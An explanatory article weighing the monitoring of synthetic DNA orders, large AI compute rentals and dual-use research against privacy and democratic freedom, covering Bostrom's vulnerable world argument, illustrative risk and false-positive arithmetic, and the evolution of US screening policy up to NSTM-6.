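# Monitoring AI research and DNA synthesis: protection against misuse, privacy and democratic freedom

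## What is monitored, and which freedoms are affected

Governments and companies check, or propose to check, three kinds of activity that could lead to mass harm: orders for synthetic DNA, the use of large amounts of computing power to build AI, and research programmes in biology and AI. Supporters want to stop small groups from building a pandemic virus or a dangerous AI system. Critics worry about what information the checks collect, who holds it, and what research the need for permission will prevent.

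The two camps often use "privacy" for several different interests and "surveillance" for schemes that have little in common. This section therefore starts with what people are doing when they come under one of these checks.

### A DNA order, a rented cluster and a virus experiment

A researcher who needs a particular gene can order it online by pasting its sequence, a string of the letters A, C, G and T, into a supplier's order form. The molecule arrives by post. DNA that a machine makes to match a customer's sequence is called synthetic DNA. Rules on it usually also cover the related molecule RNA. Both are nucleic acids, which the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Gene Synthesis Screening* (2025) describes as large molecules that carry genetic information and that all living organisms and viruses need.

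Most of this trade is harmless and much of it is useful. For instance, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention built a synthetic version of the Ebola virus to test treatments faster, according to *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a guide from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank. But the guide also explains that someone with the skill to join DNA fragments in the right order could rebuild a virus without a natural sample. A virus is essentially a stretch of genetic code in a protein shell, and the code can be short. SARS-CoV-2, the virus behind COVID-19, has about 30,000 letters, compared with 3 billion for a human. Microbiologists rebuilt poliovirus this way in 2002 for $300,000, and the Institute for Progress puts the price of the same genetic material today at under $1,000.

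Many suppliers therefore check orders before filling them, comparing the sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins (sequence screening) and looking into who is ordering it (customer screening). A match is called a sequence of concern, meaning a stretch of DNA or RNA that the screening rules link to such a pathogen or toxin. *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, likens screening to a security check and adds that nobody is trying to review every biology experiment.

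In the AI example, a firm rents several thousand specialised chips to train a large model. Compute is the computing power needed to train or run a model, and engineers measure training compute in arithmetical operations (FLOP). In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) list compute, data and algorithms as the three technical inputs to AI. Regulators care about compute because developers have reliably built more capable systems by using more of it. The compute used to train notable models doubled roughly every six months between 2010 and 2023.

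Building a large data centre can cost billions of dollars, so many developers rent computing power from cloud providers, which US rules call providers of infrastructure as a service. A provider knows who pays and how they use the hardware. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist and colleagues think this is probably enough to tell whether a customer is training a large model and how much compute the job has used. To learn what data went into the training, or whether the developer ran a specific safety test, the provider would need access to the customer's code and data. Some large technology companies run their own chips instead of renting. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) allows for treating them as compute providers too, so that they would keep records of their own use.

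Dual-use research is done for good ends, but others could use its results to cause serious harm. For example, a university virologist might propose altering a virus to find out whether it could jump to a new host. Vaccine makers might learn from the result which mutations to look for, but an attacker might also learn which ones to make. RAND's *The White House's Big Vision of AI Safety* (2024) takes its sense of "dual-use" from the Fink Report, an influential US study of biotechnology and terrorism, and applies the term to AI models on the same grounds.

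The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists seven outcomes that can trigger scrutiny, including a change in the hosts that a virus can infect. Scientists must declare in writing whether their proposed research might produce one of these outcomes. If it might, a university committee weighs the risks against the benefits, and an outside body advises the funding agency.

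### Why regulators look for control points

Regulators have a practical reason not to try to control ideas. The genomes of many dangerous viruses are already free online, and a published algorithm costs nothing to copy. Sastry and colleagues describe data, algorithms and trained models as non-rivalrous, meaning that one person can use them without leaving less for others. Once they are public, it is hard to control who uses them. A government that tried would have to monitor what people read, write and send to each other.

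The alternative is a control point, a step that anyone planning misuse must go through and that few suppliers control. Synthetic DNA is the standard example. Christine Wormuth, who heads the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, calls obtaining it the point where digital ideas become physical reality. The Institute for Progress and its partners compared it with more than 200 other places to intervene, from pipettes to biosafety cabinets, and found nothing as promising. Almost every route to an engineered pandemic requires synthetic DNA, whereas an attacker who cannot get a special breed of laboratory mouse can switch to a virus that does not need one. A DNA order also gives some clue to its purpose, unlike a pipette purchase. Only about 200 companies worldwide sell gene-length DNA, roughly 70% of them in the United States, China and the European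 Union.

AI chips have similar properties. Large clusters are hard to hide because they use so much power. Sastry and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 20,000 high-end chips would draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. The owner of a chip can lock a user out, engineers can measure the operations it performs, and a few firms dominate several key steps in its production.

Research review fits the idea less well, because a scientist doesn't need a supplier to pursue a question. The U.S. government instead ties the review to its funding, applying it to people and institutions that seek or receive federal money. Its policy still partly separates ideas from things. The prohibition covers proposals to build a new biological agent, but it covers purely computational work, including designing such an agent on a computer, only if a country, institution or person of concern takes part.

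Control points also shift as technology changes. A benchtop synthesiser makes DNA in the user's own laboratory, so no supplier handles the individual order, and better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of AI performance. Regulators who rely on a few control points will feel pressure to monitor more widely when more activity can bypass them. This seems a fair reason to judge a modest scheme partly by what it could grow into.

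### Surveillance, screening and oversight

Surveillance of a whole population collects information on everyone, or on everyone who uses some common service, before there is any reason to suspect them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that a technology could be dangerous and accessible enough to make something like this necessary. Proposals to screen DNA orders or verify the largest cloud customers are much narrower.

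Screening applies to transactions, so only people who buy the screened product or service appear in the records. Banks verify their customers and watch for illicit payments, and airlines check who is boarding. Heim and colleagues cite both as precedents for cloud providers, along with the phone and internet companies that some governments require to keep information on customers' activities.

The telecoms precedent is awkward for supporters because almost everyone has a phone, so a duty to keep phone records comes close to surveillance of the population, even though each record concerns a single call. Whether a scheme remains screening or becomes surveillance depends on how common the transaction is. Few people order genes, but millions of companies rent some computing power, so Sastry and colleagues want regulators to exempt small-scale computing. They concede that a threshold that looks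 high today could cover a sizeable part of the AI industry as ordinary use grows.

Under oversight, a regulator, auditor or review board examines how known organisations work, such as the companies that train the largest AI models or the universities that run high-risk virus programmes. It can inspect safety plans and laboratory records in detail without monitoring the general public.

The number of organisations affected varies widely. Heim and colleagues focus on cloud customers whose jobs cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars or more. The US research policy covers a much broader group, since any institution with federal life sciences funding must assess all its life sciences research against the definitions. The University of Notre Dame's *Life Sciences Research* page, which explains the policy to the university's researchers, gives a definition that covers every discipline and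 application of biology, including bioinformatics. Most projects will presumably need only a short assessment and a declaration, but a great many scientists will have to complete these.

A single scheme can mix these forms. For example, a cloud provider carries out screening when it verifies every large customer, and a regulator exercises oversight if it then questions one of those customers about its safety practices.

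### The interests behind the word "privacy"

Personal data is the most familiar kind of information monitored. *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024) reviews draft US rules under which cloud providers would collect customers' names, addresses, payment details, telephone numbers and internet addresses, and identify the people who ultimately benefit from an account. Know-your-customer rules come from banking. Scientists who apply for US federal money also hand over the names and affiliations of key staff, including foreign collaborators, and their other sources of research support. The people named in these records can be harmed if someone steals the records or draws a wrong conclusion from them.

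Monitoring can expose organisations' trade secrets. A DNA order may reveal which product a company is developing, and rivals can use the size of a training run to estimate roughly what they would have to spend to match it. Sastry and colleagues note that leading AI companies increasingly withhold such figures, and some of the details regulators want may be known only to a select group of employees. A leak from the regulator would harm the company, and it could also harm the public if it helped someone reproduce a dangerous system.

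Freedom of research and speech covers what scientists may study and publish, and it can suffer even if nothing leaks. Under the US policy, a scientist whose funded project appears to fall into the prohibited category must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. The policy also suggests that journal editors consider tougher review for manuscripts on high-risk work. The argument for these limits is that some experiments endanger people who never agreed to the risk. The U.S. Government holds that in clear cases no likely benefit outweighs this danger. But the public can also lose when research stops. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports that infectious disease specialists warn that limits on carefully regulated work could leave the country less ready for the next outbreak.

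Privacy keeps personal information secret, but it also protects citizens against the power of the state. Weakening that protection affects everyone, including people who will never order synthetic DNA or rent AI chips. Sastry and colleagues see real promise in governing AI through compute, but they warn that governments could use the same tools to infringe civil liberties and entrench authoritarian regimes. The draft cloud rules would have let US officials force a provider to close a foreign customer's account in some circumstances. Allison and Triolo thought that even friendly governments might be wary of this power unless they clearly understood how officials would decide when to use it.

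These interests are worth distinguishing mainly because they need different remedies. Encryption that hides a sequence from the screening service protects a trade secret, but the supplier still has the customer's name and address. Strict rules on personal data do not help a virologist whose funder has rejected an experiment. A scheme could keep every record secure and still give one official the power to shut a company out of the market.

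Complaints about monitoring also mention expense and delay, but these are not questions of rights. Jason Gammack, who heads a DNA company that wants mandatory screening, acknowledges in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that the checks are expensive to run, delay some orders and occasionally force a supplier to turn business away, and that a competitor that skips them may win the sale. Customers also lose time, some more than others. *Why implementation gaps could undermine synthetic nucleic acid oversight* (2025) warns that US rules on DNA sequences could overburden institutions with few resources.

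### Five questions to put to any scheme

The label on a scheme says little about which of these costs it imposes, or how heavily. The answers to five questions say more.

1. Who watches? It may be a supplier, a cloud provider, a university committee or a government office. A private company in the middle can keep most information out of official hands, but it has interests of its own. Cloud companies profit from granting access, so Sastry and colleagues would have public rules determine who gets it and leave the companies to carry them out.

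2. What do they collect? A customer's bill reveals much less than the customer's code. Heim and colleagues recommend that providers confine themselves to the essential data that a rule requires.

3. How long do they keep it? The US screening policy of November 2026 sets a minimum of eight years for DNA suppliers' records, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Old records help investigators trace the source of an attack. They also leave more for a thief, or a less scrupulous future government, to find.

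4. Who may see it? A provider can hold records privately and release them only when it finds a violation or receives a warrant. It can also have a duty to report certain customers unprompted, and Heim and colleagues think regulators may want this for large training runs. The stored data could be identical in the two cases, with very different consequences for the customer.

5. What follows when something is flagged? A DNA supplier typically looks into the customer, the institution and the intended use before it decides whether to make the sequence. Other schemes can end in a report to the police, a closed account or, for US scientists who fail to recognise and report prohibited work, up to five years without federal life sciences funding. Some flags will be false positives, harmless orders or projects that only look suspicious, so it matters a great deal whether the person concerned hears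 the reason and can contest it.

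## The case for monitoring, from watching everyone to watching a few suppliers

A company that screens DNA orders is doing something very different from a government that films its citizens all day, but people often defend both by pointing to the danger that technology may one day let a handful of individuals kill millions. In the best-known account of where that danger leads, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom concludes that surviving some technologies would require constant surveillance of everyone. A reader can accept most of the steps in his argument and still reject that conclusion.

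### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put one back. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck, since technology policy has not been especially careful.

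An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Bostrom's main example is an alternative history in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by sending a current through metal held between two sheets of glass. The physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, could not have kept this method secret for long, because other physicists would have found it too. No government could have removed all the glass, metal and batteries from circulation. Bostrom expects that extortionists, nihilists and the merely curious would have destroyed many cities.

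The hypothesis generalises from this case. If technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. The condition has three features:

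- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
- The world has no reliable way to solve problems that need cooperation between states, particularly when vital security interests are at stake.
- People and governments have a wide range of motives. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

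Bostrom says a technology creates a Type-1 vulnerability if it is so destructive and so easy to use that, under these conditions, the apocalyptic residual would almost certainly cause devastation. The easier a technology is to use, the less destructive it has to be to create this vulnerability. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could make a pathogen in that year that kills billions after a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years.

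He also describes dangers that have little to do with lone attackers: a weapon that rewards the state that strikes first, harm that builds up from millions of small selfish acts, and an experiment whose hidden flaw causes a disaster. Watching individuals helps less with these. It might even make rivalry between states more dangerous, since the bloodiest wars have depended on governments that were very good at taxing, conscripting and persuading their own people.

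The last step in Bostrom's argument is to rule out gentler remedies. Halting technology would mean ending invention nearly everywhere, which he considers a catastrophe in itself. Censorship works only until someone rediscovers the idea. Deterrence fails against people who accept their own destruction. Restricting materials works well when they are scarce but fails when they are as common as glass. This leaves policing good enough to intercept almost anyone who prepares an attack, and global governance strong enough to deal with a state that refuses to police its own territory.

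Bostrom claims only that a *general* ability to survive black balls requires both. He accepts that lesser measures could protect against a technology that depends on something scarce.

### The high-tech panopticon

Bostrom imagines a "high-tech panopticon" to show what very intensive policing might look like. The term comes from a prison design that lets one guard watch every inmate. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones. A note in the paper says the tag's Orwellian name is intentional. AI software interprets the encrypted video and sound in real time and passes anything suspicious to an officer at a monitoring station. The officer can speak to the wearer, ask for a better view, or send the police or a drone. People may take the tag off only in places that have adequate sensors of their own. The software blurs intimate body parts and can hide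 faces until an investigation needs them. Both people and software check the officers for abuse.

Bostrom calculates that if the system cost about $140 per person per year, it could cover the world for less than 1% of world GDP. For eight billion people, that would be about $1.1 trillion a year. The $140 is a price at which he thinks the system could pay for itself through lower crime, not an estimate of its actual cost. He expects technical progress to bring the price down.

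He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He offers a *pro tanto* reason for stronger surveillance, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh, and says its strength is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He does not say whether the case for stronger surveillance outweighs the case against it overall.

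Bostrom argues that waiting for a specific danger to appear could leave too little time, because the warning could be as short as hours or days, while a monitoring system would take years to build. He therefore considers building it in advance and leaving most of its powers unused. He admits that this would make "turnkey totalitarianism" possible, since a future ruler would only have to switch the system on.

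The case for the panopticon holds only if a technology of this kind exists, its ingredients are too common to control, defences cannot cope with it, and the surveillance works without doing more harm than it prevents.

### The arithmetic of access

Bostrom notes that when many people each have some independent chance of taking an action, the probability that somebody takes it approaches certainty as their number grows. This is easy to calculate. Let *n* be the number of people able to cause a catastrophe and *p* the chance that any one of them does so in a given year. Each person refrains with probability 1 − *p*. If their decisions are independent, all of them refrain with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one catastrophe that year is:

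1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p* is one in a million, the yearly risk is about 63% with a million capable people and about 0.1% with a thousand. These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody has measured *p*.

*On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) uses the same one-in-a-million figure to calculate how long a civilisation would last under the threat of engineered plagues. It compares 180,000 individuals with 2,755 organisations or people, on the view that an attacker may need a lot of money as well as knowledge. The table shows the paper's two lifespans beside the formula's results.

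| People or groups able to attack | Risk in one year | Years until the total risk reaches one half |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 0.7 |
| 180,000 | 16% | 3.8 |
| 2,755 | 0.3% | 251 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | about 690 |

In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, Sotos (2017) modelled how long civilisations survive, using one parameter for the lethality of their biotechnology and another for their psychology and society. He based the biotechnology parameter on data from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. Even with optimistic assumptions about psychology, the model's median survival time for human civilisation was decades to centuries. That range is very wide, and there is no past case to check it against.

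If *n* people are capable of an attack and each has a probability *p* of carrying one out in a given year, the yearly risk is close to *n* × *p* when that product is small. Reducing the number of capable people a thousandfold therefore lowers the risk about as much as making everyone a thousand times less likely to attack, so restricting access can sometimes replace watching everyone. Surveillance is meant to catch the attacker, who could be anyone. If most people cannot get an essential ingredient, nobody needs to watch them for signs that they might misuse it.

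Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk from Type-1 technologies by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many attackers such a technology would require. It could take anywhere from one to thousands, and halving the number of potential attackers saves civilisation only if the number required lies between the old and new totals. The same reasoning applies to restricting access, which probably has to shrink the group of capable people many times over to reduce the risk much.

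The formula assumes that people decide independently, which is doubtful. If the million capable people belong to a thousand groups of a thousand, and each group acts as one, there are only a thousand separate decisions. The yearly risk then drops from 63% to 0.1%, even though each person's chance of taking part is still one in a million. Imitation has the opposite effect. Bostrom expects more people to think of mass destruction once somebody has carried out an attack, so one success could raise *p* for everyone else.

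People also differ in how dangerous they are. In the example with 2,755 possible attackers, *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* calculates that if just one of them had a 15% yearly chance of causing a plague, the median lifespan would fall from 251 years to 4.2. A rule that shuts out a million harmless people but misses that one attacker would do very little to reduce the risk.

### Few attackers and better defences

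Critics can fairly object that hardly anyone wants to destroy civilisation. Most violent groups want territory, concessions or attention, and a plague that also killed their supporters would not help them get these. Governments can sometimes deter such groups or bargain with them. People who want destruction for its own sake are rarer, and they still need skill, money and usually helpers.

Bostrom answers that a tiny fraction of a huge population is still a lot of people. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would be impossible to deter, which would mean over 8,000 people worldwide. He also notes that Al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo both sought nuclear and biological weapons. This is good evidence that the motive exists, but neither group caused a catastrophe with such a weapon. The task may be harder than it looks, the people drawn to it may be bad at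 it, or existing safeguards may work. Each explanation implies a different *p*, and there are too few historical cases to tell which is right.

Another objection is that technology helps defenders too. Fast vaccines, good masks and better air filters could make an engineered virus much less dangerous without anyone watching the person who made it. Bostrom's framework allows for this, since a period of vulnerability can end when protection becomes good enough, and a technology that existing defences can handle is not a black ball. He also wants governments and funders to speed up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones.

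An attacker may need only one release, while a vaccine has to reach billions of people, so inventing the weapon and the remedy in the same year would not guarantee safety. But the definition of a black ball assumes that ordinary defences fail, so anyone who wants to build a panopticon must still show that some real technology meets that definition.

The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, thinks researchers should try to identify black balls before anyone turns to surveillance. He proposes mapping possible technologies and the links between them, like the "tech tree" in a strategy game, so that society can find and avoid the dangerous branches. He concedes that the task may look impossibly complex but puts the burden of proof on those who say it can't be done. Even if the map can be made, it could be dangerous. Bostrom warns that risk assessment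 itself can produce hazardous information, and a good guide to black balls would interest attackers too.

### Surveillance as a catastrophe of its own

The strongest objection to the panopticon holds even if one shares Bostrom's concern for the survival of civilisation. A system able to stop every secret plot could also stop every secret attempt to remove a tyrant. Its operators would have strong reasons to protect their own position, and a worldwide system would leave no free country outside it to resist or set a better example. Governments have killed enormous numbers of their own citizens with far weaker tools. People who want power would also have a new reason to seek it, since they could gain control of the system.

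Bostrom raises much of this himself. He says that despots could use better social control to protect themselves from rebellion, and that a world government captured by a bad enough ideology might end political progress permanently. He also quotes Sanchez's 2013 warning about compulsory home cameras that officials may activate only with a warrant. Officials might respect the law for many years, but the system would be hard to dismantle if worse people later took charge.

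Surveillance could even create some of the attackers it is meant to stop. Ćirković argues that totalitarian rule radicalises both its followers and its victims, and that gradually expanding surveillance could contribute to this. He names the effect after Ye Wenjie, a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who invites aliens to invade Earth after Red Guards kill her father. In the formula, heavy surveillance might raise *p*. Ćirković cites the novel and scholarship on totalitarianism but no data on actual attackers, so the size of the effect is unknown.

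Monitoring would harm innocent people even if its operators were honest. Suppose 8,000 of the world's eight billion people are planning mass murder and the software wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand. It would produce about eight million false positives, or a thousand for each plotter. Bostrom thinks that after attacks had ruined a few major cities, the public might well support jailing a hundred innocent people for each plotter.

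His main reply is that careful design could reduce the danger of tyranny. Several independent bodies might have to consent before the system could operate, and each official might see only the information needed for a given decision. He also suggests that a well-meant system built in calm times could prevent a worse one built in a panic. He leaves open how likely these safeguards are to work, and critics have good reason to press him on this, because a global system would give people little chance to correct a mistake.

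The balance of risks between the two sides depends heavily on how many people can attack. Suppose, again for illustration, that total surveillance prevents every attack but carries a 1% yearly chance of permanent tyranny, and that tyranny would be as bad as an attack. If a million people are capable of attacking, surveillance removes a 63% yearly risk and looks worthwhile. If only a thousand are, it removes a 0.1% risk and creates a risk of tyranny ten times larger. Restricting access therefore weakens the case for watching everyone.

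### The complaint that Bostrom is misread

Critics also worry about how officials might use the argument. Futurism, a technology news site, reported that Bostrom argues mass government surveillance "will be necessary" to stop humanity's own technology from destroying it. Without Bostrom's conditions, this claim appeals to any government that already wants more power.

Bostrom rejects that reading. He told Cherwell, the Oxford student newspaper, that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". He says it identifies what a general defence against black balls would require. Ćirković has his own doubts about surveillance, but he also thinks some critics have misunderstood Bostrom. He reads the proposed measures as proportional to the size of the threat.

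The complaint is fair as far as the reasoning goes, since Bostrom repeatedly declines to recommend the panopticon. But he published the paper in a policy journal, with a list of policy implications at the front. One is that a general defence would need "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance", sometimes before the dangerous technology exists. He admits that he discusses the possible downsides very little, because he considers them well known. He also presented the idea at a TED conference and, with Matthew van der Merwe, to general readers in *How vulnerable is the world?* Even an author who states every condition can expect some of them to be lost before the idea reaches policymakers. It seems reasonable to ask for a much fuller account of the dangers when the subject is the surveillance of everyone on Earth.

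### The narrower case for control points

Leong (2020), in *Is some kind of minimally-invasive mass surveillance required for catastrophic risk prevention?*, suggested a middle way, a system that would look only for threats above a certain scale. A student of information science replied that governments would soon lobby to use it against ordinary terrorism as well. This spread of a monitoring power beyond its original purpose is called function creep. The student also expected constant observation to make people less creative and outspoken, even with strong privacy guarantees, because many would not believe the guarantees.

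The student preferred targeted record-keeping. US gun dealers must keep records of their sales for at least 20 years, and synthetic biology companies could do something similar. Leong suspected that such limited systems would fail once one person could kill thousands or millions. Higher stakes call for a lower failure rate, but a system monitoring eight billion people would not necessarily fail less often than one monitoring a few hundred suppliers.

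Bostrom's practical suggestions are closer to the student's than to the panopticon. He would start with partial measures such as background checks for staff in certain laboratories, tighter know-your-customer rules for biotechnology suppliers, and better tracking of key materials and equipment. He would also have a few closely monitored providers make DNA as a service, instead of letting anyone buy a synthesis machine. Some laboratories would then lose the convenience and confidentiality of making their own DNA, and amateur biologists might need licences. Bostrom doubts that the benefits of amateur work, such as a house plant that glows in the dark, justify spreading the ability to misuse biology.

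The case for monitoring a few suppliers needs fewer assumptions than the case for monitoring everyone. It does not assume a technology that would destroy civilization by default, because preventing one serious attack might justify a cheap check on a few suppliers. Monitoring suppliers also keeps most people out of the records. But it works only if attackers have no easy substitute for the controlled step.

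In the earlier example with a million capable people, a check that independently stopped 99% of attacks would cut the yearly risk from 63% to about 1%, and one that stopped 90% would cut it to 9.5%. If one attacker in ten can find a supplier that does not screen, or can make the DNA on a benchtop synthesiser, better screening elsewhere cannot bring the risk below 9.5%. Bostrom notes that existing controls on access to dangerous pathogens have this problem, because attackers can look for a country with laxer rules. Those controls also concentrate on physical samples, while the danger increasingly comes from information and technology. He warns that targeted measures cover only some scenarios and may not last.

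Determined states are harder to stop. A government can build its own synthesis machines, order its suppliers to skip the checks, or shelter a group that other countries would arrest. Screening may delay such a government but is unlikely to stop it, so the case for control points must either exclude state programmes or rely on treaties, inspections and deterrence to contain them.

This limit affects AI differently from DNA. Bostrom discusses the race to build superintelligent AI mainly as a problem of incentives, in which a leading developer may have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead to someone more reckless. If only a few organisations have enough compute to compete, there are already few possible offenders, and a check on compute mostly shows what these powerful organisations are doing, though one of them may be the government that runs the check.

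## Screening DNA orders and the people who place them

Software can usually check the sequence in a DNA order within seconds, but vetting the customer takes staff time and produces most of the sensitive data.

For years, US DNA suppliers largely vouched for their own checks. On 5 November 2026, the White House issued NSTM-6, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, which backs those checks with government tests and penalties.

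### From upload to delivery

Suppose a university virologist needs a gene from a dangerous virus to develop a vaccine. She pastes its 1,500-letter sequence into a supplier's website and enters her name, delivery address and payment details. The supplier now holds part of her unpublished research alongside her contact details, and it also has to confirm her identity. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* compares an international standard, British guidance, an industry protocol and the US rules of 2024. Under all four, suppliers should verify every customer's identity, even for harmless orders.

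Under the 2024 rules, sequence-screening software examined every stretch of 200 nucleotides, the chemical units of DNA. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a stretch counted as a sequence of concern if its closest match belonged to an agent on a federal control list, unless an unregulated organism had the identical sequence. Without that exception, many harmless genes would be flagged, because dangerous microbes share a lot of DNA with their harmless relatives.

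*A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* describes SecureDNA, which checks orders in encrypted form and returns a verdict faster than most web pages load. The verdict is "accepted", "alert" or "denied", and it comes with a signed, timestamped record of the check and a map of any matches to controlled sequences. Even an automatic check therefore creates new data about what matched, where and when.

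The virologist's gene does match, so a person has to review it. *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* says that screening flags about 5% of orders and that reviewing one flag can take several hours. An expert must first decide whether the match is real. The paper suggests removing "housekeeping genes", which run a cell's basic functions, from the databases to reduce false positives.

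Here the match is real, and the supplier asks the virologist where she works and what she plans to do with the gene. Under the standards, suppliers ask these questions only of customers who order sequences of concern, so most customers never face them. Those who do may have to describe an experiment their rivals don't know about.

Screening can also involve people who didn't place the order. *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, a page from ASPR, the US health department's preparedness office, describes federal guidance under which third-party vendors should verify each recipient of a sequence of concern, and everyone involved should keep records of the transfer. A colleague who later receives some of the DNA the virologist ordered could appear in those records without ever dealing with the supplier.

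The supplier can now fill the order, hold it and ask for more information, or refuse it. Many large suppliers belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group with a common screening protocol. *Next Steps for Access to Safe, Secure DNA Synthesis* quotes an earlier version of the protocol, under which members would supply genes from regulated pathogens only to genuine government laboratories, universities, non-profit research institutions and industrial laboratories "demonstrably engaged in legitimate research". The virologist qualifies, so the supplier ships her gene.

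The supplier keeps her file for at least eight years, the minimum under NSTM-6, so someone who opened it in 2034 might learn what she ordered, who employed her and how she justified the project. The file on a customer whose order raised no flag contains much less. If the supplier had been unable to resolve its doubts about her, it would also have had to report them to the federal authorities.

### One malicious order in ten million

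Nobody has the figures to say how many people like the virologist a screening system will question for each real attacker, but a hypothetical example shows the scale of the problem. Assume that suppliers receive 10 million orders a year, one of which is malicious, and that the software flags 95% of malicious orders and 1% of harmless ones.

The harmless orders produce about 100,000 flags (9,999,999 × 0.01). The malicious order produces 0.95 of a flag on average. The chance that any particular flag points to the attacker is therefore:

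0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 100,000) ≈ 1 in 105,000

A better detection rate would hardly change this. Even software that never missed an attacker would flag about 100,000 innocent customers for each guilty one. Cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would help much more, reducing that number to about 10,000.

Human review has a similar effect. Suppose reviewers correctly clear 99% of the harmless flags but also clear the malicious order one time in ten, because the attacker has a convincing story. About 1,000 innocent customers remain under suspicion, and the chance that a remaining flag points to the attacker rises to roughly 1 in 1,170, about 90 times higher than before the review. But the chance of missing the attacker grows from 5% to 14.5%, because the order can now escape either by getting past the software or by fooling a reviewer.

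Reviewing 100,000 flags at three hours each would occupy about 170 full-time staff. *Practical Questions* estimates that 5% of real orders raise a flag. At that rate, reviewing the flags from the 10 million orders would occupy over 800.

Flags probably cluster in laboratories that study pathogens and often order real sequences of concern, although the example assumes that they are spread randomly among customers. Suppliers get to know these customers and can presumably clear them faster. But the same scientists will have to explain themselves repeatedly, and suppliers will accumulate the most records on them.

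The arithmetic matters most for reports to the authorities. The hypothetical system would send the police about 1,000 innocent names a year if it reported only customers whom a reviewer could not clear, and 100,000 if it reported every match. Under NSTM-6, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, suppliers report concerns they cannot resolve, and the verified screeners, who run the sequence check, report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI.

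The effect of the screeners' channel on privacy depends largely on which orders count as "flagged". If screeners reported every raw match, officials would have a fairly good list of the country's pathogen researchers but almost no information about who is dangerous. A duty to report only after human review would be much easier to defend on privacy grounds. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that sets measurement standards, is responsible for timelines and procedures.

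### From voluntary guidance to NSTM-6

*The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces American screening back to the laboratory synthesis of poliovirus in 2002. Private groups wrote the first screening software in the mid-2000s, and suppliers formed consortia that bought or developed their own. The government followed with voluntary guidance in 2010. According to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, this was the first such guidance from any national government. It focused on whole genomes of listed agents. Officials revised it in 2023, partly because scientists could by then rebuild these agents from fragments.

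The rules first gained some force in April 2024, when the White House tied them to federal funding. The Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) grew out of President Biden's executive order on AI. Anyone with federal life sciences funding would have to buy synthetic DNA, and machines for making it, from suppliers that followed the framework. According to a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, *White House publishes framework for Nucleic Acid Screening*, suppliers were to screen orders and customers, report suspicious orders to the FBI, keep records and meet some basic information security requirements.

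The framework's weak point was that a supplier qualified by declaring its own compliance, and it could choose its own screening software. The declaration could be as brief as Molecular Assemblies' *Attestation to White House Nucleic Acid Screening Framework*, a short paragraph in which the company states that it complies and promises to update the statement if anything changes. Rutgers, a university in New Jersey, told its researchers to ask their funding agencies which suppliers had made such declarations, and strongly recommended buying from members of the industry consortium.

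In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but the replacement came 15 months late. The Engineering Biology Research Consortium, or EBRC (2025), responded to the order with recommendations for an enforceable system. Meanwhile the old text still contained a second stage, due on 13 October 2026. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* lists the main changes in that stage. Suppliers would check stretches of 50 nucleotides instead of 200. They would also look for sequences known to make something toxic or infectious, even if they did not come from a listed agent, and for short pieces that a customer could join into a sequence of concern.

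Companies had reason to be confused about whether the framework still applied. ChinaTalk wrote that the Trump administration had "nixed" it, but on 2 October 2026 the lawyer Ashwin Ram warned that suppliers would have to meet the new standard in eleven days. He added in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (2026) that the government had not issued the guidance it had promised on how to judge a sequence by its function.

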